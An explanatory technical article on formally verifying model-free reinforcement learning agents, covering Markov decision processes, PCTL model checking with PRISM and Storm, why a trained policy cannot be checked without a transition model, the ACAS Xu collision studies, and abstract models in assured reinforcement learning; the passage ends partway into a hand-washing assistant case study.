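# Verifying model-free reinforcement learning agents: the missing transition model and how abstraction supplies one

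## Markov decision processes, model checking and model-free learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Model checking is a branch of formal verification in which software works through all the states of a mathematical model to compute whether a stated property holds, such as whether the system reaches an unsafe state only rarely. Both fields describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which suggests training an agent with reinforcement learning and then verifying it with a model checker. This is difficult for the large family of model-free learning algorithms, because they never produce the part of the MDP that a model checker needs.

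### States, actions and the chain that a policy induces

An MDP describes a world that moves in discrete steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state, and the next state follows at random. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP, in the form that verification tools use, as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function Tr, a reward function, and labels such as "goal" or "collision" that mark the states where they hold. Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The rewards serve only to train the agent, and verification does not need them.

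These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. Whoever designs the states therefore has to include any information that affects the probabilities. For example, if a robot's chance of getting home depends on its battery level, the battery level has to be part of the state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution. The policy is now usually a neural network that maps a description of the state to a score or probability for each action.

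Once a policy fixes the actions, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has only states and transition probabilities. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a toy model that illustrates this. A patient starts in state 0. Treatment a0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7. Treatment a1 leads to death with probability 0.6 and to state 1 with probability 0.4. State 1 offers a single treatment, after which the patient survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2. The patient therefore dies with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 under a policy that starts with a0, and with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 under one that starts with a1. The risk is nearly five times higher under the second policy, although the MDP is the same. A claim about an agent's safety is a claim about the induced chain,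 which depends on both the policy and Tr.

### Model checking as a calculation

The toy model contains no loops, so multiplying along its few paths is enough. Most systems do contain loops. Suppose that an agent is in a state called "near". At each step it reaches the goal with probability 0.7, stays where it is with probability 0.2, and fails with probability 0.1. It can fail at once, or stay once and then fail, or stay twice and then fail, and so on without end. A model checker does not list these paths. It treats the probability of ever failing from "near" as an unknown x and writes down what a single step does to it:

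x = 0.1 + 0.2x

The agent fails immediately with probability 0.1 and returns to its starting state with probability 0.2, where its probability of failing is again x. Reaching the goal adds nothing to x, because the agent can no longer fail once it is there. Hence x = 0.1 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.125.

Kwiatkowska and Parker set out the general method in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*. It has one unknown per state, the probability of failure from that state. A search through the graph of transitions finds the states from which failure is impossible, which get the value 0, and those from which it is certain, which get the value 1. The value of every other state equals the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. These equations form a linear system with exactly one solution.

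For large systems the software often solves the equations by repeated substitution. Starting from x = 0, the equation for "near" gives 0.1, then 0.12, 0.124 and 0.1248, approaching 0.125. These intermediate values are the probabilities of failing within one, two, three and four steps, so a program that stops too soon reports too low a risk. For this reason, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists exact rational arithmetic and safeguards against premature stopping among the tool's features.

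Simulation instead estimates the probability of failure from sampled runs. A thousand runs from "near" should produce about 125 failures, give or take ten or so, and the estimate has the same margin of error. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, a thousand runs will almost certainly include no failures. Solving the equations gives the probability of even such a rare failure, provided that the transition probabilities in them are right.

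To pose a question to a model checker, an engineer writes it in a formal language. The usual one for these models is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In the notation of PRISM, a widely used model checker, a requirement on the example looks like this:

`P<=0.2 [ F "fail" ]`

Read aloud, it is "the probability that the agent eventually fails is at most 0.2". The letter F stands for "eventually". The state "near" satisfies this requirement, because 0.125 is below 0.2, and it would violate the same requirement with a bound of 0.1. The manual page PRISM's *The P operator* covers the common variations:

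- `P=? [ F "fail" ]` requests the number itself, here 0.125.
- `P<=0.01 [ F<=100 "unsafe" ]` adds a time limit: "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.01".
- `P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "goal" ]` uses the operator "until": "with probability at least 0.99, the agent reaches the goal without colliding on the way".

A checker can also analyze an MDP without a chosen policy by computing the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve. Gross did this for a sepsis model with 717 states, which other researchers had derived from about 17,000 patient records. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best. These bounds describe the environment, and finding where a particular trained agent falls between them requires the induced chain.

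PRISM and Storm are two model checkers that recur in this field. PRISM is also the language in which most people write their models. Each line of a PRISM model names a condition on the state, an action, and the possible next states with their probabilities. Storm, open-source since 2017, reads the same language. Given a model and a property, a checker reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the computer has run out of memory or time. Hensel and colleagues count this last case as a regular outcome, and it is common because each added variable multiplies the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by Storm's developers, models a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, the model has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and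 four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

### Learning without transition probabilities

Everything so far has taken Tr as given. Q-learning, the classic model-free algorithm, does without it. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, describe an agent that learns to act optimally from the consequences of its actions, with no need "to build maps of the domains". The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The number estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the agent knows four things: the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received, and the state s′ in which it landed. It then changes a single entry of the table:

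Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far each update moves the entry. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The maximum is taken over all actions b available in s′.

In the "near" example, let the reward be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a current entry of 0.5. If the agent reaches the goal, the entry rises to 0.55. If it fails, the entry drops to 0.45. If it stays, the entry becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.495. The probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 don't appear in this arithmetic. They affect the entry only through how often each outcome occurs. Over many visits, the agent reaches the goal about seven times in ten, so upward corrections outnumber downward ones in the right proportion. The agent uses each sampled next state once, then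 discards it. It keeps only one number per action, from which the three probabilities cannot be recovered.

Q-learning can find the optimal values without Tr. Watkins and Dayan proved that its table converges to them if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. They also noted that an agent that stored its experience and replayed it indefinitely would end up with the best actions for the sample of the environment it had observed, just as if it had estimated a model and solved it. The learner therefore receives information about transitions, but plain Q-learning does not keep it. Later model-free algorithms do not estimate Tr either. They replace the table with a neural network or adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, as the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does.

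Model-based learning, by contrast, keeps statistics on where each action led and computes a policy from the estimated transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) compares the two approaches on a maze with 3,277 states. The model-based method Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience, compared with 531,000 for Q-learning, but used about six times as much computation.

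### Checking a trained policy when a model exists

An agent that learned without a model can still be checked if someone else supplies one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) starts from an MDP of the environment written in PRISM, a trained policy, and a PCTL property.

The program begins at the initial state and queries the policy for its action probabilities. It keeps every action with nonzero probability, looks up in the MDP where those actions can lead, and adds these next states to the model. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. The model therefore excludes states the policy can never reach and actions it never takes.

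The program then merges the remaining actions in each state into a single set of transition probabilities, weighting each action by how often the policy chooses it:

Tr′(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × Tr(s, a, s′)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. In the paper's small grid example, the action "up" leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, and the policy chooses "up" at A with probability 0.3. That action therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the chain's transition from A to B. The finished chain goes to Storm, which computes the probability that the property holds.

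For stochastic policies, an earlier version of the method followed only the most probable action in each state, which can miss unsafe behavior. Suppose a policy takes a safe action 99% of the time at each step and otherwise takes one that causes a crash. A chain built from only the most probable action contains no crash, but the real agent has about a 63% probability of crashing within 100 steps.

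Gross and Spieker found a similarly stark case in Crazy Climber, a simplified PRISM version of a video game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. They trained a policy with PPO and computed the probability that the player eventually collides with an object.

| What the model includes | States | Transitions | Probability of collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable action only | 8,192 | 32,768 | 0.0 | 146 s |
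| Every action of non-zero probability | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.0 | 1,313 s |

The figure of 0.0 is correct for an agent that always takes its most probable action, which is how some developers deploy their agents, but it is wrong for the stochastic policy that training produced. The figure of 1.0 also needs careful interpretation, because the property sets no time limit and a small chance of collision that recurs for ever makes an eventual collision certain. That is probably what happened here, in which case a bound on the number of steps would give a better measure of how well the agent climbs. In the other two games tested, the shortcut and the full construction gave the same probabilities, but the only way to find that out is to build the larger chain.

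Storm built and checked the entire Crazy Climber MDP, with the same 40,960 states but no policy, in 0.4 seconds. Nearly all of the 1,313 seconds must therefore have gone into constructing the chain, which required querying the neural network once per state. These queries are slow, but they let the method treat the network as a black box, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't limit what it can check. The method does require a memoryless policy and discrete states and actions.

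Following the policy also saves memory, and sometimes this saving makes a check possible. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the underlying tool, modelled an agent avoiding two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full MDP had 1,077,628 states and about 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain induced by a trained policy had almost as many states but only 29.3 million transitions, and Storm could check it. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the induced chain was too large.

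The construction works the same way regardless of where the policy comes from. In Gross's weight-space experiments, a language model wrote the network's weights directly, with no training, and Gross checked the result with the same tool. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the construction to language models that choose the actions themselves. However, the construction takes Tr, and therefore every transition in the induced chain, from a PRISM model, and nobody has written one for most environments in which model-free agents learn.

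## Why a trained policy cannot be checked on its own

Suppose a robot stands at a ledge and can go forward or turn back. If it goes forward, it reaches its goal (a reward of +10), stops short (0) or falls (−10). Turning back always earns 5. Two environments, A and B, differ only in the probabilities of the three outcomes of going forward.

| Environment | Goal | Stop | Fall | Value of "forward" | Value of "turn back" |
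|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 | 5 |

A Q-learning agent learns the values 8 and 5 in both environments, so it goes forward in both. The two agents have the same table and policy, but the one in A never falls and the one in B falls one time in ten. The requirement `P<=0.01 [ F "fall" ]` therefore holds in A and fails in B. Because the agents are identical, examining the agent alone cannot show whether the requirement holds.

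A heavier penalty for falling does not solve this, because it only changes which environments give the agent the same values. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 10, the value of "forward" in B drops to −91, and the agent there turns back. But in a third environment, where the probabilities are 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, the value of "forward" is 9 − 1 = 8, the same as in A, and a robot that goes forward 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of falling at least once.

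### Checking one decision at a time

Engineers can check which actions a policy chooses without knowing what those actions do. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification. The engineer picks a set of inputs, such as all sensor readings close to a given one, and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier determines whether any of those inputs produces a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and its network must not choose "forward" under any sensor noise within a fixed bound.

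Such a set contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier cannot try them one by one. Verifiers commonly pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a tiny network might have one input, the distance d to an obstacle, and one hidden neuron, h = max(0, 2d − 1). It gives "forward" a score of 3h and "turn" a score of 1 − h. If the sensor reads 0.5 with an error of up to 0.1, then d lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and h lies between 0 and 0.2. The score for "forward" is then at most 0.6 and the score for "turn" is at least 0.8, which proves that the network turns at every distance in the range.

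In larger networks, the computed ranges tend to be wider than the true ones, and they may overlap even though the network never makes the forbidden choice. The verifier then splits the input region and tries again on each part, but the number of parts grows exponentially in the worst case. Other tools use constraint solvers to search for a violating input and return it as a counterexample.

Marzari and colleagues describe step-wise tools as the most mature in the field. These tools have a yearly competition, with common file formats for networks and properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A seventh edition followed in Lisbon (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

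Multi-step verification checks whether the agent can reach an unsafe state at any point in a run. It examines the closed loop, in which the policy and the environment run together and each step feeds the next. There are no standard benchmarks for it, which the survey attributes to the difficulty of modeling dynamics, uncertainty and properties that extend over time. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table cover more than one step.

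Some step-wise tools map the whole region of inputs where a network makes a forbidden choice, instead of only giving a yes or no. For one vertical collision-avoidance network, the survey lists an exact method that took 6,352 seconds and a sampling-based one that covered 90.5% of the region in 0.3 seconds. But someone still has to decide which choices to forbid, which is easy in front of a wall and harder at the ledge. A verifier could prove that the network goes forward from every position within 10 cm of the edge. That would be equally true in A and B, but whether going forward is acceptable depends on the probability of a fall.

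### Collision-avoidance networks that pass local checks

Local checks can also miss failures even when everyone agrees on the right action. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers modeled encounters as an MDP and computed the advice with dynamic programming, which requires known transition probabilities. The resulting lookup table took up over 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes how neural networks trained to approximate such a table reduce the storage by a factor of 1,000. These networks did not come from model-free learning, but good individual decisions do not guarantee a safe flight, however a network was trained.

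The version that researchers usually study has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, one network selects one of five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Two of the properties require that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Some other checks failed or timed out, and one failure revealed an input for which a network's output differed from the original table.

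Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analyzed the closed loop. Their assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backward from collisions, in these steps:

1. They divided all collision states (under 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation) into about 1.27 million small sets.
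2. For each set, they used the equations of flight to compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and kept the ones where the networks gave the advice that leads to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

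The search usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one case, the network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Turning is the right decision, and it would pass a local check. In another case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the network steers it back. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wraps around from −π to π.

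The same method can also prove safety under narrower conditions. When the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs had no collisions in any of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes to check. Bak and Tran found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

Random simulation found far fewer of these problems. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number developers had used in earlier testing. A batch contained 17.07 collisions on average when the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. At that rate, roughly 93 batches in 100 would contain no collisions. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, say more generally that searching for counterexamples is effective at finding bugs but gives weaker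 guarantees than model checking.

Bak and Tran needed the equations of flight for their backward search. With a known model, a check of single decisions can even yield a proof that covers unlimited time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) show this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* for a car that follows another car. They first use the equations of motion to prove that the cars never collide if the acceleration always stays within certain limits, which depend on the current gap and relative speed. A step-wise verifier then proves that the network respects these limits in every relevant state. The second proof covers only single decisions, but the limits come from the first, which needs the model.

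### Transitions too rare to sample

If the transition probabilities are unknown, an engineer can estimate them by running the agent and counting what happens. Suppose that going forward at the ledge causes a fall with probability 0.001. The probability of seeing no falls in 1,000 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If no fall is seen, the estimated model has no transition from the ledge to a fall, and a model checker will correctly calculate from this wrong model that the probability of falling is 0. Seeing at least one fall with 95% confidence takes 2,995 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05.

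Those attempts cover only one action in one state. If the robot reaches the ledge once every 200 steps, collecting them takes about 600,000 steps. Every other state-action pair that might have a rare transition needs its own samples, and estimating the probability of a rare transition accurately takes many more samples than observing it once.

By the same formula, an engineer who sees no falls in n attempts can be 95% confident that the probability of a fall is below about 3/n. For 1,000 attempts, this bound is 0.003. A robot that falls at that rate would fall about 30 times in its next 10,000 attempts.

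Engineers can also skip the model and simulate complete runs. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) explains that, for properties with a time limit, this gives a statistical guarantee without knowing how the system works inside. It compares the method to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the sample size, not the population size. If 299 simulated runs all succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs fail, however many states the environment has.

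This is a real guarantee, and for moderate risks it may be all an engineer needs. It requires many more runs when the acceptable risk is small. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure. The results apply only to the policy tested, so retraining the agent means starting again. If the runs take place in the real world, each failure also does damage.

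### Errors that grow with the number of steps

With a transition model, one can reuse the same data for many policies and properties, but small errors in the model can accumulate over a run. Let ε be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states, from any state under the policy. Each step adds at most ε to the error in the model's probability of failure, so after k steps the error is at most kε.

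Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive a sharper limit by tracking how much the model's predictions overlap with reality. At the start the overlap is complete, because both begin in the same state. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it. After k steps, at least (1 − ε)ᵏ remains, so the probability of failure is wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. (Lobel and Parr use a measure of error twice as large as ε, so their formula contains ε/2.) For ε = 0.001, the two limits compare as follows:

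| Steps | Simple limit, kε | Sharper limit, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00996 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 10 (meaningless for a probability) | 0.99995 |

The sharper limit cannot be improved in general, because some systems reach it. Lobel and Parr give a two-state example, which also shows how a model can miss a danger. Suppose an agent in a safe state fails permanently with probability 0.001 at each step, and the model omits this transition. The model checker then computes a failure probability of 0 for any number of steps, although the true probability is 63% after 1,000 steps.

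The same model could still be accurate enough to train an agent, even though it is far too inaccurate to verify one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the rewards modeled correctly, Lobel and Parr's formula limits the error in an agent's expected reward to about 9% of the maximum, even over an unlimited run. Discounting makes later steps count for less in training, but for verification a crash at step 900 is as bad as a crash at step 1.

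*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a tighter analysis of the error is not available, so improvements have to come from the way a simulator is trained. The limits describe the worst case. Errors in states the policy never visits do no harm, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, but an engineer would need information about the true probabilities to know that this had happened.

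### Properties without a time limit

The requirement at the ledge, `P<=0.01 [ F "fall" ]`, covers all future time, and no finite amount of data is enough to check such a property in general. Suppose an agent spends a million steps in a safe region without leaving. Leaving may be impossible, in which case the agent will never fail. Or the agent may leave with probability 10⁻⁸ at each step and then fail, in which case it is certain to fail eventually. Even in the second case, it would stay in the region for all million steps 99% of the time, so the data would hardly help us distinguish a failure probability of 0 from a failure probability of 1. However long the record is, some exit probabilities are too small to detect.

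Daca and colleagues make the same point with a small Markov chain that has a target state. Based on the observed runs, the chain appears to reach the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise get stuck in a loop of two states. If the loop has an exit to the target that no run has taken yet, the true probability is 1.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives related results for learning when an agent's goal is a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for describing individual runs. In one example, an agent has two actions and does not know which of two environments it is in. In the first, one action leads to the goal with probability p, and the other leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the actions swap roles. Until the agent has seen one of these transitions, it can only guess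 which action is right.

To limit the probability of a wrong choice to δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 samples if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. As p approaches zero, the number grows without limit. If p is unknown, it is therefore impossible to tell whether the agent has collected enough samples.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every property that cannot be decided within any fixed number of steps. For these properties, no learning algorithm can offer a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee across all environments. Under such a guarantee, the learned policy is very likely to be close to the best one after a number of samples that does not depend on the unknown probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee do exist for properties that can be decided within a fixed number of steps.

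Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no such algorithm exists for the requirement to stay safe forever. They also show that even a nearly perfect model can lead to an unsafe policy. In their example, lowering two transition probabilities from 1 to 1 − δ changes which policy is best, and the new best policy has no chance of staying safe in the original environment, however small δ is.

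The two impossibility proofs concern the search for a good policy, which is a harder task than checking a fixed one. But the example from Daca and colleagues shows that checking runs into the same problem, a transition too rare to have appeared in the data. Extra knowledge can restore a guarantee in either task:

- **A time limit.** Over 1,000 steps, an exit with probability 10⁻⁸ adds at most 0.00001 to the probability of failure. Whether the exit exists then makes almost no difference to the answer.
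- **The smallest transition probability.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, none can stay hidden for long. After about 500 visits to each state in a suspected loop, Daca and colleagues can be 99% confident that the loop has no exit.
- **A map of the possible transitions.** Alur and colleagues point to a learning algorithm that has a guarantee if it knows which transitions can occur, even without knowing their probabilities.

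How realistic these assumptions are depends on the system. Daca and colleagues note that bounds on reaction rates are usually known in chemistry, and that the smallest probability is easy to read off a model written in PRISM. For a robot working outdoors, probably no one could give the probability of the rarest gust of wind. A time limit is easier to justify because every robot has a limited service life, but the errors described in the previous section become large if that life is long.

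### Missing transitions, opaque networks and too many states

A missing transition model is one reason trained policies are hard to verify. It is easy to confuse with two others: the environment can have too many states for a model checker, and the neural network can be too complicated for a person to read. Each problem can occur without the others and needs a different remedy.

The ledge has a handful of states, and its agent is a table with two numbers. Even with an agent this small and transparent, we can't determine whether it is safe without knowing the probability of a fall. That probability has to come from outside the policy, for example from an expert, a simulator, the laws of physics or recorded data. Most existing methods assume this information is available. Marzari and colleagues list that assumption among the field's open problems, because real environments change and rarely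 match their models exactly.

An opaque network is often less of an obstacle than it seems. Bak and Tran, like Gross and Spieker, treat their networks as black boxes and query them state by state, which works if there aren't too many states. If the states are continuous and rounding them would change the system too much, step-wise verifiers can use range calculations to find which actions are possible across a whole region.

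A system can have too many states for a model checker to handle even when every transition is known, as on the 12 × 12 obstacle grid. The usual remedy is abstraction, which merges many detailed states into a few, but merging states can make the transition probabilities harder to define.

Suppose the ledge has a dry side, where going forward never causes a fall, and a wet side, where it causes one with probability 0.1. An abstract model merges both sides into a single state called "ledge". A policy that approaches on the wet side one time in five falls from "ledge" with probability 0.02, while one that approaches on the wet side half the time falls with probability 0.05. A fall probability estimated from the first policy's runs would therefore be wrong for the second, although the environment is the same.

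A more cautious model could record only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.1, and the model checker could use the worst value in that range. This is a simple case of a sound over-approximation, a model that includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the checker finds the cautious model safe, both policies are safe. But the checker may also reject a policy that always keeps to the dry side and never falls.

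## A flag-collecting robot and a hand-washing assistant: the abstract model written by hand

The most direct way to get a missing transition model is to write one. Engineers can rarely describe every state of an environment, but they may know enough about the few features that matter for safety. *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) uses this partial knowledge in a training method called assured reinforcement learning.

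The method puts verification before training. Engineers write a small abstract MDP, and a model checker looks for policies in it that meet the safety requirements. A model-free agent then learns in the full environment, but it can only take actions that fit the chosen abstract policy.

### A building with four guarded doorways

In the first of two case studies, a robot collects six flags in a building with five rooms and two halls, then heads for a goal area. Cameras watch four of the doorways, and the mission ends if a camera detects the robot. The probability of detection depends on which part of the doorway the robot crosses:

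| Doorway | Direct view | Partial view | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A – Room A | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Hall B – Room B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Hall B – Room C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Room C – Room E | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The robot starts without any of this information. Its owners want it to collect flags and come back, so they set two constraints. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.75, which is `P>=0.75 [ F "goal" ]` in PRISM's notation. Its expected score must also exceed 2, with one point for each flag and one for reaching the goal.

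### Merging positions into rooms

The full MDP has 14,976 states, one for each combination of 234 positions and 64 possible sets of collected flags. The abstract MDP replaces the robot's exact position with the room or hall it is in. There are seven of these, so the abstract MDP has 7 × 64 = 448 states. It also uses coarser actions, such as "Go to Room A", which replaces a series of single steps. Researchers call such a compound action an option.

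Formally, a function z maps each detailed state s to an abstract state z(s). The probability that option o leads from abstract state s̄ to abstract state s̄′ is a weighted sum:

T̄(s̄, o, s̄′) = Σₛ w(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, o)

The outer sum covers the detailed states s that z maps to s̄, and the inner sum covers those that z maps to s̄′. The inner sum is the probability of moving from s to any state in s̄′. The weight w(s) is the fraction of the agent's time in s̄ that it spends in s, so the weights within each abstract state add up to 1.

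The detailed states in this example are the three parts of the doorway to Room A, with detection probabilities of 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06 per crossing. If a robot uses each part equally often, the parts have equal weight and its overall detection probability is (0.18 + 0.12 + 0.06)/3 = 0.12 per crossing. A robot that always uses the hidden part has a detection probability of 0.06. The abstract transition probability therefore depends on the policy, as it did at the wet and dry ledge.

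This dependence is awkward for a model-free learner. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) defines a state's weight under a given policy as its share of the policy's visits to the group of states merged together. Those visits depend on the policy, which does not exist before training, and on the detailed transition probabilities, which the learner never estimates. The map z alone does not determine the abstract MDP. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that different weights turn the same merging of states into many different abstract MDPs, and that the merged process may not even have the Markov property.

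Mason and colleagues cite Marthi's *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (2007) for the weights. Marthi used abstraction to speed up learning, where a poor weight makes training take longer, but in verification it can make the verdict wrong. Mason and colleagues avoid estimating weights by assuming that the robot will learn to cross where the view is hidden, so they enter only the hidden-view probabilities in the abstract model.

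### From abstract policies to a trained robot

A short route runs from Hall A into Room A, back to Hall A, and through Room D to the goal, passing one camera twice. If both crossings are hidden, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.94² = 0.88, which satisfies the requirement of 0.75. Crossing in partial view lowers the probability to 0.88² = 0.77, which is still enough. Crossing in direct view lowers it to 0.82² = 0.67, so the route no longer meets the requirement.

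An abstract policy chooses an exit for each location and set of flags. Four of the seven locations have more than one exit, which gives 256 choices and about 4 × 10⁹⁹ possible policies. Mason and colleagues generated 10,000 of them at random and had PRISM check each one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, 2018), a fuller account of the work, reports a total time of 45 minutes. The search kept 14 policies that met both constraints and discarded others that met them but duplicated the results of a policy it already had.

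The researchers picked three of these 14 policies, each with a different trade-off between safety and flags. Readers can recompute the three policies' figures from the PRISM code in Mason's appendix. Policy A's figures match a robot that visits one of the two rooms off Hall B, and policy B's match one that visits both. Policy C's match a robot that goes through Room C to Room E, where there are two flags, and back. That robot reaches the goal with probability 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.95 = 0.78. All three robots also pick up the unguarded flag in Room D.

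The robot then trains with Q-learning in the full environment. If the abstract policy never enters Room A, the software removes the action "north" at the position just below the doorway to Room A. The robot moves freely inside the permitted rooms and still has to find the flags and the safest part of each doorway. The restrictions stay in place after training.

| Restriction | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected score | Training episodes |
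|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
| Policy B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
| Policy C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

These results come from five training runs per row, with 10,000 test missions for each final policy. The restricted robots matched the model checker's predictions for both quantities. The unrestricted robot did not meet the safety requirement, and it also scored lower than policy C.

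Much of this gap reflects how hard the task is to learn. The risk of detection differs by only 5 to 7 percentage points between neighboring parts of a doorway, so a robot needs many captures to tell them apart. It also has to learn each doorway again for every set of flags it might be carrying. A restricted robot faces fewer doorways, in a fixed order. Mason let the unrestricted robot train for over a billion episodes without finding a better policy, and suggests that even more training might bring it within the constraints by coincidence. That is doubtful given the published numbers. If we ignore discounting, the rewards favor collecting all six flags, and a robot that did so would reach the goal only 62% of the time even if it made every crossing in hidden view.

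Mason also tried two other safe-learning methods. One, which assumes the worst possible outcome of every action, produced a robot that went straight to the goal and collected no flags. The other, which gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, met both constraints at several settings, one of which gave a probability of 0.80 and a score of 3.4. So the task could be solved without an abstract model. But Mason had to find these settings by trial and error, with a long training run for each, and could only tell whether one worked by testing the finished robot.

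### Prompting a person with dementia

The second study simulates a system that helps a person with dementia wash their hands. The person moves between 13 stages, such as "tap on" or "hands soaped", and sometimes repeats a step or goes back to an earlier one. At each stage the system can stay silent or give a spoken prompt, in a voice that varies in gender, sternness and volume. It learns which voice works best. After too many mistakes, it calls a caregiver.

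Mason and colleagues want a caregiver to come at least once every one to four days. With five hand-washings a day, the probability of a call should therefore be constrained to between 0.05 and 0.2 per wash. Within that range, the system should make as few calls and prompts as possible, because frequent prompts cause distress.

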